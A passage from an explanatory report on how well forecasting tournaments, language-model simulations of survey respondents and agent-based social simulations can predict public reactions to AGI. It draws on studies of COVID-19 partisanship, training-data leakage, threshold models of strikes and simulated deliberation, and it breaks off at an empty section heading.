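Errors were larger in the first six months of the forecast than in the last six, with an average MASE of 3.16 against 2.59. Forecasts usually get less accurate further into the future. But many measures moved sharply when the pandemic began and then drifted back toward their old levels, and the teams seem to have started from the most recent figures they had. Their forecasts were therefore least accurate during the upheaval, when a government would most have wanted them.

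A second tournament began in November 2020, with 120 teams and six more months of data. This time the scientists beat all three simple methods on five measures, although on polarization their errors were about twice those of the straight-line trend. Among teams that entered both tournaments, the average MASE for the same six months fell from 2.54 in their May forecasts to 1.99 in their fall forecasts. Seeing the early response evidently helped, and forecasters could benefit in the same way if AGI arrives gradually.

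About half the teams used statistical models, and the rest relied on theory or intuition. The statistical forecasts were more accurate overall, and theory alone didn't do significantly better on any measure. Simple models also did better than complicated ones. Teams' confidence in their forecasts had no relation to their accuracy. These results are discouraging for predicting how people will respond to AGI, because forecasters have no past data on that response and will have to rely much more on theory and intuition.

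### A language model from before the pandemic

Researchers can also test a model on a past event that was not in the data used to build it, which is called retrodiction. GPT-3 suits this because its training text ended in October 2019, just before COVID-19 appeared. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) used GPT-3 to simulate how American liberals and conservatives of 2019 would have reacted to the pandemic.

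The researchers began each prompt by describing the speaker as either a strong conservative, lifelong Republican and Trump voter or a strong liberal, lifelong Democrat and Clinton voter. They then stated that COVID-19 was a major political issue and that there was controversy over, for example, compulsory face masks. They ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "I believe this is a", for GPT-3 to complete. They covered 49 issues in 179 wordings and collected 500 completions per wording for each type of speaker, or 179,000 in all.

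A second model measured whether each GPT-3 completion was closer in meaning to one phrase or its opposite, such as "good idea" or "bad idea". The researchers counted a prediction as correct if the difference between the liberal and conservative completions matched the direction of the partisan gap in real surveys. GPT-3 was correct in 84% of cases.

| Subject | Mostly right | Wrong or unclear |
|---|---|---|
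| Vaccines | Liberals more willing to get vaccinated and to support mandates | Conservatives more in favor of requiring proof of vaccination on planes and in restaurants |
| Masks | Liberals more willing to wear them and to support mandates | No clear difference over whether masks work |
| Lockdowns | Liberals more in favor of closing businesses and banning large gatherings | Liberals more in favor of both closing schools and keeping them open |
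| The virus | Liberals more approving of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Conservatives more afraid of the virus |

On 35 of 37 questions about familiar issues such as abortion and gun control, or about 95%, GPT-3 got the direction right with most wordings. It was somewhat less accurate on the new subject but still did well.

Random guessing would get the direction right half the time. If 84% means 41 of the 49 issues, guessing on all 49 would do at least as well about once in a million tries. Kozlowski and colleagues also ran statistical tests that account for related questions, and in every test the probability of such a result by chance was below 0.001.

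These calculations show that GPT-3 wasn't guessing separately on each issue, but all 49 issues belong to one pandemic, and many of them are versions of the same question, which is whether liberals or conservatives would favor stricter precautions. Someone who guessed "liberals" in 2019 would have got most of them right, including the questions about proof of vaccination that GPT-3 got wrong. Guessing "conservatives" would have been mostly wrong but reasonable, because psychologists had linked conservatism to fear of threats and contamination, and Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014. GPT-3 therefore got an open question right, but as evidence of how it would do on another event, this result is closer to one success than to 41.

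The researchers also knew which questions to ask. In October 2019, few people would have thought to poll Americans about masks in shops. The equivalent question for AGI might be about a ban on AI office work, or about something that sounds odd today, such as a law requiring a human to sign every payslip.

### Direction without size or timing

GPT-3's scores can't show how large the gap in opinion between two groups will be. A forecast that clerical staff will support a ban more than managers do is correct whether the real gap is 30 points or 3. The scores measure how close GPT-3's phrases are to "good idea" on a scale from −1 to 1, and nobody knows how to convert that into a percentage of voters. With 500 completions on each side, even a small difference in wording can be statistically significant. In one case, conservatives were more in favor of keeping businesses open when the unfinished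 sentence began "I think", but liberals were more in favor when it began "I believe that".

The prompts also had no timeline. The earliest surveys about the virus found little difference between the parties, but by March 2020 the difference was sizable. A forecast of partisan division would have been mostly wrong at first and right a few weeks later. For AGI the delay could be longer or shorter, and a government that had to pass a law in the meantime would face a different public from the one forecast.

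### Would AGI divide people along existing lines?

Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that the pandemic served to "advance history along its track rather than change the rails". They argue that people interpreted the virus through beliefs they already had, which made the political division largely predictable.

They added "This is because" to some of GPT-3's answers to see which beliefs it had drawn on, then sorted the reasons it gave. Liberal speakers tended to cite safety and trust in science and government. Conservative speakers more often cited freedom, and many said they distrusted the authorities.

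But GPT-3 also wrongly predicted that conservatives would be more afraid of the virus than liberals. Its simulated conservatives often described the virus as a foreign biological weapon, while some simulated liberals were unafraid because they trusted scientists to deal with it. Both attitudes fit the beliefs that produced the correct answers. Text from 2019 was therefore consistent with the division that occurred, but also with one in which conservatives demanded strict measures against a foreign threat. The researchers accept that events could have gone differently, and that President Trump's early statements may have helped determine which division emerged.

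People could just as easily combine their existing beliefs about AGI in different ways. Democrats generally favor more regulation of business, and in the AP-NORC poll they were more worried than Republicans about the pace of AI, so they might be more likely to support a ban on the office service. But Republicans might come to see the service as an attack on ordinary working people by a few rich technology companies, or as a security risk if a Chinese firm supplied it. Since many adults trust neither party to handle AI, party leaders could still influence which party is more supportive of a ban.

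People might also divide by whether they still have jobs, or by whether they own shares in AI companies. Partisan labels would then explain less than they did in the pandemic. The old partisan divisions seem most likely to hold at first, while people argue about familiar remedies such as bans, taxes and unemployment benefits. The pandemic debate was also about familiar questions of what a government may require of people and how far to trust it.

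### Predictions scored after the model was built

The cleanest test is to predict an outcome before it happens. Zhang and colleagues came close to this when they used SocioVerse2 to estimate the purchasing managers' index, a monthly measure of whether American manufacturers report better or worse business. They simulated 300 firms. Each month, a program updated the firms' orders, production and employment using the information then available, and a language model answered the index's survey as each firm's purchasing manager.

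The following results cover the 32 months after the model's stated knowledge cutoff (the date when its training text is supposed to end).

| Method | Average error, in index points | Got the direction of change right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated firms | 0.892 | 58.6% |
| Same as last month | 0.894 | makes no prediction |
| Market consensus | 0.922 | 51.7% |

The simulation's advantage over repeating last month's figure was a negligible 0.002 points. Its lead in predicting the direction was also small, since the percentages are consistent with 17 and 15 correct calls out of 29 months. The simulation was less accurate than usual during the tariff shocks of 2025, when it should have been most useful.

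Zhang and colleagues report better results for consumer confidence, which they estimated by having GPT-4o answer survey questions for 5,000 simulated households. Over three months of US data after the model's stated cutoff, the average error was 2.74 index points, against 3.53 for the best statistical method, but three months is too short to establish much. The system also combined the households' answers with the previous month's official figure, and no such figure exists for the response to AGI. When the researchers removed this step in a separate test, the error nearly doubled, from 1.36 to 2.53.

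The household simulation was especially accurate during past shocks, including the COVID-19 crash and the outbreak of war in Ukraine. But all of those shocks came before GPT-4o's stated cutoff, so its training data may have included consumers' reactions. Both systems also received each month's news before estimating that month's index, and nobody can supply the news about AGI in advance.

Election forecasts can be checked against public results. Verasight created 1,000 personas for each of 14 competitive Senate races in 2026, matched them to the 2024 election results and current party identification, and used a version of GPT-6 to estimate how each persona would vote. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before election day and compared them with polling averages from the same date.

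| | Synthetic respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Part of each error came from leaning toward Republicans everywhere, and part from misjudging individual races. The two parts combine as follows:

(root-mean-square error)² = (average lean)² + (typical error around that lean)²

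Without their lean, the synthetic forecasts would have missed by about 6.0 points and the polls by about 5.1, so the synthetic respondents were also somewhat worse at telling one race from another. An independent replication would be useful, because fourteen races are a small sample, the returns were preliminary, and Verasight has a stake in the result. Verasight did, however, also publish the size of the polls' errors, which reflected poorly on the polls.

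Verasight's synthetic voters usually got the direction of differences between demographic groups right but understated their size. Chen and colleagues had found that simulated groups differed too much. The discrepancy may be partly because Verasight asked for the probability of each vote. Researchers therefore can't assume that simulations always exaggerate group differences and correct for this by shrinking every gap.

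The largest errors were among young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. These groups have weak ties to a party, so a persona provides less information for predicting their answers. If few people have settled views about AGI when it arrives, much of the population could be similarly hard to predict. Enns reports in *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, published earlier by the same company, that synthetic answers came close to those of 1,500 real adults on the most common poll questions but failed on most new ones.

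### Models that already know the answer

Waiting for results takes months or years, so researchers often test models on past events instead. This works only if the model has no information about what happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways such information leaks into these tests.

A model's stated training cutoff may be wrong. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues asked this version when President Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that it had no information about a meeting. When their prompt began by giving its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered November 15. They note that this could have been a good guess, since newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October. Developers can also add later information when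 they train a model to be a better assistant.

This uncertainty affects the consumer confidence results. Zhang and colleagues give March 2026 as the cutoff for the GPT-4o model they used, more than two years later than the date OpenAI gave for the 2024 version. If the later date is right, the model could have read about nearly all the months their results cover, leaving only the three they counted for a fair test. The earlier date would leave many more.

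Search engines also leak information about later events through their rankings. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 put the city's Institute of Virology near the top, because later events had changed how the search engine ranked older pages. A simulation of early 2020 that used such a search would give its simulated people hints about the pandemic.

The choice of questions can reveal an answer. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a model on "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question already has an answer, it must be no. Similarly, a list of questions about masks, vaccines and school closures is a fairly good hint that a pandemic became a political fight.

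*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) cites research by Li and colleagues in which telling a modern model to forget everything after a certain date left a 52% gap between it and a model that had never learned the later information.

Arunkumar and colleagues measured memory more directly by giving language models the date of a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asking whether the American economy had grown at an annual rate of more than 2%. A model that hadn't read about the outcome should do no better than chance, because the date contains no economic data. They scored the answers by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

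Some models that couldn't have known most of the answers scored as high as 0.64. One with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 onward. The researchers attribute this to associations between dates and good or bad economic times, which happened to match the true answers. A score of 0.6 therefore doesn't show that a model remembers anything. To detect memory, they compared seven modern models with a series of models trained only on text from before each year tested. Six of the seven did significantly better than that series on the same questions.

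It is less clear how much this memory improves forecasts. When the researchers used the models to help estimate economic growth, any benefit from hindsight was too small for their test to detect. But a lucky association can inflate scores on a test of public reactions as easily as memory can, so GPT-3's 84% on the pandemic should be compared with the score of a crude rule such as "Democrats want more regulation", as well as with a coin flip.

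### Language models trained only on old text

The safest way to prevent leaked knowledge is to train a model only on text that predates the event. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a chat model for each year from 1999 to 2024, using only text available by the end of that year. They also used another model to remove any training conversations that mentioned something from after 1999.

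To check whether the models had been trained on events after their cutoffs, researchers asked each one to complete a list of American presidents. None correctly named a president elected after its cutoff. This is reassuring, but the models also failed on 16 of the 83 answers that could have been in their training data, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the data excluded later events.

These models are weak by current standards. They were trained on about 70 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a commercial chatbot of similar size, was trained on 2.2 trillion. When an automatic judge compared answers to everyday requests, it preferred those from the old-text models only 13 to 17% of the time.

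Language models with no knowledge of later events can be used to set a lower limit on how much of another model's success is genuine. In a study by He and colleagues, one such model picked stocks from news headlines. Its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, was 0.95, compared with 1.76 for a larger modern model. At least 54% of the larger model's performance was therefore possible without knowing the future. The rest could have come from memory or from greater ability, and this comparison can't separate the two.

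Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) went back much further in *A Language Model from 1913*. They built TypewriterLM from books, parliamentary debates and court records published between 1700 and 1913. They then taught it to follow instructions using example answers worded almost entirely from historical sources, to keep modern ideas out. They also tested Talkie, a larger model with a 1930 cutoff.

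| Share of events the model could explain and date correctly | Before its cutoff | After its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, best version | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Talkie, chat version | 34.5% | 0.0% |

Little knowledge of events after the models' cutoff dates seems to have entered their training data, though TypewriterLM has so little knowledge of history that its failures to recall later events are weak evidence of this. Luo and colleagues traced one leak, TypewriterLM's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act, to a library catalog that dated a whole series of volumes by its first year. They note another in Talkie, which could name the president in 1936.

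With such models, researchers could repeat the COVID-19 study for many other shocks. Kozlowski and colleagues recommend training models in chronological order for this kind of work. For example, a model whose training data ends in 2000 could predict reactions to the September 11 attacks, and one whose data ends in 2007 could do so for the financial crisis. Researchers would then compare the predictions with polls from the months after each event.

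Ebola would be a particularly useful case because it divided the parties differently from COVID-19. If a model from 2013 predicted that Republicans would worry more about Ebola, and one from 2019 predicted that Democrats would favor stricter measures against COVID-19, the models would have distinguished between the two epidemics. If both predicted that Democrats would be more cautious, GPT-3's success would look like the result of a fixed stereotype that happened to fit.

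Such a program would have few events to test on, because large shocks are rare. Predicting eight out of ten correctly would leave a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49 to 94% for the method's true success rate. If a small model failed, its designers wouldn't know whether the public's reaction was unpredictable or the model was too weak to predict it. Models trained only on very old text are hard to check, because regular national opinion polls began only in the 1930s. In addition, almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library, whose authors weren't typical of the public in 1913.

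After the mass layoffs of federal employees in 2025, it was too late to ask experts what they had thought of each agency beforehand, because the layoffs may have changed their opinions. In *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, Wu (2025) instead had three models released before the layoffs judge which of two agencies people saw as more liberal, for every pair among 123 agencies. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with a 2014 survey of federal executives, although the models may have read about that survey. If researchers keep copies of today's models, which were trained before AGI, they will be able to run a similar test once AGI has arrived. That would help them understand the response afterward, but it won't help anyone prepare for it.

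### From past shocks to AGI

If a method predicted reactions to 20 past shocks well, that record would support its forecast about AGI only if AGI resembles those shocks in whatever made the method succeed.

Whether a method that predicted reactions to past events would also work for AGI depends on what it assumes. A method that assumes people judge new rules by how much they trust the government might predict reactions to both a pandemic and a terrorist attack. It would also work for AGI if trust still drove opinion, but it would fail if people cared mainly about whether they could still earn a living. A method could also do well on past events by assuming that life eventually returns to normal, since many of the measures in the forecasting tournaments moved back toward their old levels within a year. That assumption may fail if AI permanently takes over most office work.

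Testing a method on very different shocks gives researchers some evidence of how well it would predict reactions to a new one. If it predicts reactions to epidemics but not to factory closures, they have found a limit to its use. If its errors don't grow as the shocks become less familiar, that is some reason to trust it on another unfamiliar event. But AGI may be unlike any of the shocks tested. In that case, past results can't show which forecast is right, just as the available data can't show which of two models is right when both fit it equally well.

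A rough calculation shows how much depends on resemblance. Say that a method gets the direction of partisan differences right 84% of the time for events like those in its record, and is no better than a coin for other events. If there is a 60% chance that AGI is like the past events, the chance of a correct prediction is

0.6 × 84% + 0.4 × 50% ≈ 70%

If the chance of resemblance is 20%, the answer is about 57%, and even a perfect record on past shocks would raise it only to 60%.

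## Why matching individual answers does not reproduce social change

A simulation could correctly predict how every office worker in the country would answer a poll about the AI service and still be wrong about what they would do, because people respond to what others do. A payroll clerk who would never strike alone may walk out once half the people on her floor have, and a union may drop its campaign for a ban if only a dozen people come to the first rally.

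A simulation of social change therefore must also correctly model who hears from whom, the order in which people act, what the rules allow and what people give up with each choice. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, point out that the same population can behave very differently under a different voting rule or a different way of ranking posts. They argue that researchers often treat these as implementation details and concentrate on making the simulated people sound human. If the simulated workers only talk, a labor ministry can't use them to test severance pay, which works by changing what people can afford.

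### One worker in a hundred

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how much can depend on a single person. The main example was a riot, but the same reasoning applies to strikes. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person does. In a group of 100 office workers, with one at each threshold from 0 to 99, the worker with threshold 0 walks out alone. This meets the threshold of the next worker, who follows, and each new walkout brings out another worker until all 100 are on strike.

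If the one worker with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead, the first worker still walks out, but nobody is willing to be the second striker, so the strike stops at one person.

In symbols, let r(t) be the share of workers on strike on day t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

and the strike stops growing when F(r) = r.

The two groups differ only slightly. In the first, 1% of workers have threshold 1 and 1% have threshold 2. In the second, no workers have threshold 1 and 2% have threshold 2. The TVD between them is ½ × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01, less than a quarter of the average error of Imam's European model, which started from the true national results. A poll might not show any difference between the groups. If a pollster asked whether people would strike regardless of what others did, exactly one worker in each group would say yes.

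The example has exactly one person at each threshold, but Granovetter found a similar jump when thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation was below about 12.2, no more than about six people in 100 joined. Just above that value, nearly everyone did. Bell curves with standard deviations of 12.1 and 12.3 therefore produce very different outcomes, even though the TVD between them is below 0.01.

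This matters for synthetic respondents because they tend to vary too little. If real thresholds had a standard deviation of 13 and simulated ones had 10, both with an average of 25, nearly all the real workers would strike, but only about one in 100 simulated workers would.

Real populations may be less fragile than this. Granovetter's workers follow their thresholds exactly, whereas real people sometimes join early or stay home for no particular reason. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave simulated people a small chance of acting against their thresholds, about 3% on average. They drew groups of 100 from a population right at Granovetter's jump. Without this randomness, about a quarter of the groups ended with nearly everyone taking part, and the rest stalled. With it, every group reached full participation within 25 rounds, because a few people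 joined early and filled the gaps between thresholds. Groups of 1,000 got there in 10 rounds, while groups of 10 stayed unpredictable. A national movement is therefore unlikely to depend on whether one person joins.

Randomness can also make outcomes harder to predict. Macy and Evtushenko found that when too few people are willing to go first, chance actions sometimes set off a movement that would otherwise never have started. They suggest that this may help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring. Friendships don't necessarily strengthen a movement. All 100 people in one of Granovetter's groups joined, but when he let friends count for more than strangers, the same group most often ended with one participant.

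Researchers could ask office workers how many colleagues would have to strike before they joined. But the answers could have hypothetical bias, and in Granovetter's example, getting one person's threshold wrong by one changes the number of strikers from 100 to one.

### Same odds, different outcomes

Imagine that two payroll clerks each strike half the time. They may decide together or independently.

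| Outcome | They decide together | They decide independently |
|---|---|---|
| Both strike | 50% | 25% |
| One strikes | 0% | 50% |
| Neither strikes | 50% | 25% |

Each clerk's probability of striking is the same in both columns, so a test that compared individuals would find a perfect match. But if one clerk is enough to run the payroll, staff go unpaid half the time in the first case and a quarter of the time in the second. The difference grows with the number of people. The chance that at least 60 of 100 workers will strike is 50% if they all decide together, but about 3% if they decide independently.

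Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, state the general result. Let H stand for humans, L for language models playing them, and m for the condition they face, such as whether a ban is on the ballot. Even if

P_L(action of person i at time t | m) = P_H(action of person i at time t | m)

for every person, time and condition, it doesn't follow that

P_L(whole history | m) = P_H(whole history | m)

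In the proof, two people each choose 0 or 1 at random and then choose again. The first person repeats the earlier choice. In one condition, the second person learns what the first chose. A human copies that choice, while a simulated person picks the other number. Each person still has a 50% chance of choosing 1 in each round. Yet sharing the information raises the chance that their second choices match from 50% to 100% among humans and lowers it to 0% in the simulation. A researcher who checked only the individual probabilities would get the direction of the effect wrong.

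The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. To find out, Zheng and colleagues turned classic human studies into 30 simulated experiments. Each put a group of simulated people through a situation under conditions that differed in one social factor, such as a penalty or who could see what. The researchers then checked whether the group's behavior changed in the same direction as in the human study. They also asked the same language models directly to predict the direction of the effect.

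Each model's score is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction, so 0 means as many wrong as right. The best of the eight models, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 when asked directly to judge the effect. When it played the participants, it got 66% of the directions right and 21% wrong, for a score of 0.453. The lowest simulation score was 0.140. All eight models scored higher when judging the effect directly than when simulating the participants.

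Averaged over the models, simulation did about as well as direct judgment in social psychology (0.508 against 0.521). In the experiments on networks and communication, which are the closest to the spread of a protest, it scored 0.011 against 0.596 for direct judgment. Results were also worse when more steps separated the change from its outcome, for example when people had to respond to one another over several rounds. This fits the idea that small errors build up, but there were only 30 experiments, and the longer ones may have been harder for other reasons.

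Some obvious remedies didn't clearly help. Putting GLM-5.3's own prediction into the simulation raised its score only to 0.520, which could be chance, and doubling the number of simulated people gave the same score. Rewording the general instruction about playing a role affected the score far more. Scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.593 depending on the paraphrase, a wider gap than the one between the best and worst of the eight models.

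Asking a model directly what would happen, without a simulation, may work less well for AGI than for these classic studies. The models' training data probably covers many of the studies, so some of their good judgments may be recall. There are no studies of the response to AGI for them to recall.

### A debate in which listening hardly mattered

In 2017 a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Organizers surveyed them at the start, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day discussion. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the process with 498 simulated people, each given the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real survey respondent. The simulated citizens read summaries of both sides' arguments, then debated in groups of six for three rounds.

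The researchers also ran a "sealed monologue", in which each simulated citizen spoke three times without seeing what anyone else had said. The table shows support for resuming construction among those who took a side.

| | At the start | After information | After debate | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
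| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |
| Four other models | 29–51% | 34–41% | 31–49% | 28–48% |

All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel favored resuming it, even though every model gave the panel's actual recommendation when asked directly. Each model's debate result was within 9 points of its sealed monologue result, so most of the movement didn't depend on hearing anyone else.

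The same thing happened in debates on other policy questions, where the simulated citizens started evenly divided. With the main model, 35 to 50% of the citizens changed sides, depending on the question. But with five of the six models, groups ended with nearly the same views even when no citizen could hear the others. Two other language models rated the main model's debates as respectful and increasingly responsive, so a reader of the transcripts could easily have concluded that the citizens were persuading one another.

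Jang and colleagues then gave the simulated citizens the same argument with different source labels. In every model, fewer citizens changed sides when the argument was labeled as another participant's than when it had no source. When it was labeled as the citizen's own earlier statement, 81 to 93% changed sides.

The comparison with the real panel was somewhat unfair, because three short rounds are a poor substitute for three days with experts and moderators. The real total also barely moved during the discussion, so predicting that nobody would change sides would have beaten all six models. The real participants may still have influenced one another, with equal numbers switching in each direction, but the organizers didn't release the individual records that would show this.

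A simulated town meeting about the AI office service could go wrong in the same way. Support for a ban might rise steadily during the debate because of bias in the language model, and an observer would mistakenly attribute the rise to the speeches.

### An economic law that coin flips obey

Some simulations do reproduce a known collective pattern, but this is weak evidence if the pattern would have appeared anyway. In EconAgent, for example, language models play households that decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. The EconAgent paper reports that this simulated economy reproduced Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.918.

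Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, rebuilt EconAgent's economy and found that its output depends almost entirely on how many people work:

output ≈ a + b × (1 − unemployment rate)

where b is positive. Higher unemployment therefore means lower output, whatever makes people stop working. When Itkin had every worker decide by coin flip, the correlation was −0.998, even closer to −1 than with language models. The match to Okun's law is an accounting identity and contains no information about behavior.

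EconAgent also produced a Phillips curve, in which inflation tends to be lower when unemployment is higher, with a correlation of −0.619. This result does reflect the simulated households' behavior, because the rules don't force it. It arises if people become more willing to work when prices rise. But the strength of the correlation depends on the prompt. With one language model, Itkin got correlations from +0.04 to −0.73 by changing how the prompt described inflation and whether it asked for reasoning. So producing the curve doesn't show that the simulated households make the choices real households would make.

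Simulations of AI's effects can have the same problem. For example, the equations of Aparicio and colleagues have a fall in labor demand built in. Itkin recommends first replacing the simulated people with random choices and giving no credit for any pattern that remains. Hu and colleagues tried random choices in their wage simulation, which served as a similar check.

### Nothing to lose

These failures may have a common cause. *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) calls language models "predictors, not parties" because they learn to predict text and neither gain nor lose from the events they predict. Cooperation is a problem only for people who could benefit themselves by leaving others worse off. A worker deciding whether to strike, for example, has to weigh the wages they would lose against the hope of benefiting from a strike in which only others lose wages.

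Training a model on text about people might not be enough, because a text usually records what someone did and what followed, but not what would have followed from another choice. A news story may report that a clerk crossed a picket line, but not what would have happened to her if she had stayed out. A model trained on thousands of such stories may still represent the incentives behind them poorly.

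Downes and colleagues accept that an outsider who doesn't share the interests of the people being forecast could in principle model their cooperation perfectly. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out a good simulation. It does give a reason not to assume that skill at predicting text will carry over to simulation, so experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

Their own experiment was a pilot with 540 simulated agents, played by three language models. In groups of four, the agents took materials from a shared store over eight periods. For some of them, the amounts had no lasting consequences. Others had a reserve of 50 units, paid 20 units each period and left the game for good if the reserve ran out. If x is the average amount taken per period, the reserve lasts to the end only if

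50 + 8x − (8 × 20) ≥ 0

which gives x ≥ 13.75. The agents could take up to 36.

Afterward, each surviving agent stated how much it would take in response to each possible amount the others might take. A free rider would take the maximum whatever the others did. None of these agents in the pilot was a free rider, compared with roughly 30% of people in human samples from a comparable exercise.

Downes and colleagues admit, however, that their game contained no real dilemma. The store granted every request in full and no agent could hurt another, so no agent could free ride, which means benefiting from others' restraint. The human figure also comes from a different game, in which people contribute to a common fund. All agents in the same condition received identical prompts, so it isn't surprising that they behaved alike. The contrast between 0 and 30% is therefore very weak evidence for the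 theory. Language models can free ride in other settings, and Downes and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which reasoning models did so in public goods games.

The bankruptcies are harder to dismiss, because between 22 and 32% of the agents with a reserve ran out, depending on the model, although they could have had more by asking. They seem to have followed the familiar story in which a shared resource calls for restraint, even when restraint bankrupted them. Having a reserve did change the stated plans of two of the three models. When others took little, Llama's agents planned to take about 18 units, close to what they needed to stay in the game, instead of 30. But they may have been solving the arithmetic in the prompt rather than caring about the result.

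Downes and colleagues propose a rule for deciding what to simulate, though they don't discuss lost income or status. They think language models may be adequate for simulating the spread of opinions, customs and conventions, but not for bargaining, punishment or collective action. The office-work case involves both kinds of behavior. Jokes about the AI service and rumors of layoffs might spread through a simulated population much as they would through a real one. But whether a clerk with two months' savings accepts a pay cut or breaks a strike depends on what she stands to lose.

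A modeler can give each simulated clerk a bank balance that falls every month. The pilot suggests that this would affect the answers of some models, but its method let a quarter of the agents go bankrupt for no reason, so it would be a poor guide to how people handle debt. Lost status is harder to represent as a number because it depends on how family and neighbors treat someone, and perhaps on whether everyone she compares herself with has lost the same thing. People have written a great deal about losing their jobs, so a language model can describe the shame convincingly. To learn whether that shame changes simulated votes and strikes by the right amount, researchers would have to compare the simulation with records of real people, such as workers whose factories closed.

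The two position papers disagree on the remedy. Li and Tao blame poorly specified environments, so on their account better rules and incentives should help. Downes and colleagues expect the problem to remain until developers train models on the consequences of their actions. The pilot can't settle the disagreement because its environment was poor by both papers' standards.

### How researchers check simulated societies

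Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies in which language models played people who influenced one another. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the behavior seemed believable, and 22 used such checks as their main evidence. Some researchers had a language model judge the simulation. About half of the studies included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg consider progress over older agent-based models. One person classified all the studies, so a second reader might have counted a few differently. The search was done in March 2025, so it missed later work such as the Korean experiment.

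The reviewers also found that researchers often checked the wrong thing. If a simulation is meant to show how a social network's ranking system affects its users, comparing how often simulated and real users share what they see would be a more useful test than checking whether the posts read like real ones. One study in the review did examine this kind of influence, in a simulation of the forum Reddit, and found that early votes swayed simulated users more than real ones.

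Matching a well-known social pattern can be misleading too. Language models are trained on research about echo chambers, so a simulation in which echo chambers form may be repeating published findings. Larooij and Törnberg also warn that a model's answers can become erratic when events have little or no precedent. A researcher may then be unable to tell whether varied answers reflect real uncertainty about how the public would respond or the model's unreliability.

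Supporters of simulation can partly answer this objection by arguing that a model of society doesn't need to get every person right, just as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Itkin makes this case for simulated societies by replacing each language model with a simple formula fitted to its answers. When everyone responds to the same national figure, such as the inflation rate, the error from this substitution shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of people, so a population 100 times larger has a tenth of the error. When people respond to what is happening in their own communities, the error stops shrinking, however large the population.

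Reactions to AGI would probably depend on both national news and local experience, so this answer would cover only some of them. Averaging removes only errors that differ at random from person to person. If every simulated worker is too cooperative, adding a million more won't correct that. Itkin's formulas also imitate language models rather than people.

Larooij and Törnberg see some hope for validation. They ask researchers to use human data and repeated runs to test the specific mechanism a simulation is about. Anthis and colleagues, who support simulation, are also optimistic. For the office-work case, a research team could start with ordinary pay disputes and check whether walkouts spread through a simulated workforce as they did through the real one. But strikes over pay work because the employer needs the strikers back, and an employer who can buy the same work at a tenth of the cost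 may not need them.

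## What goes wrong when simulated answers are treated as evidence

Suppose a research team ran this check, and walkouts spread through its simulated workforce much as they had through the real one. The team would have a good predictor of strikes over pay. That wouldn't justify studying the simulated workers in place of real ones to find out, for instance, why workers struck or what they would do about the AI service.

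### Prediction and substitution

*LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, a position paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, is about the distinction between prediction and substitution. A prediction succeeds if it matches what people turn out to do. Substitution means learning about society from simulated people instead of real ones, which requires the simulation's answers to reveal the process that produces people's answers.

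The paper uses the distinction to explain how GPT-4 could succeed at predicting experiments while synthetic respondents failed other tests. It accepts the GPT-4 result but argues that this result can't justify replacing human respondents or experiments.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested for indirect effects, in which one thing affects another through a third. For example, liking a subject might improve students' grades by making them work harder. On seven paths the human data showed no significant indirect effect, but the pooled synthetic data showed one on four of them. If a labor ministry sees simulated clerks become more confident after a training course and then stop supporting a ban, it may waste money on confidence-building that has no such effect on real clerks.

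Some objections to replacing human respondents with simulated ones would apply even if the simulation were accurate. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites work by Agnew and colleagues, who found that proposals to replace research participants conflict with values such as representation and inclusion. For example, a survey about a ban on AI office work is partly a way for office workers to be heard, and they lose it if a ministry consults only simulated workers.

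### Three ways to get the same result

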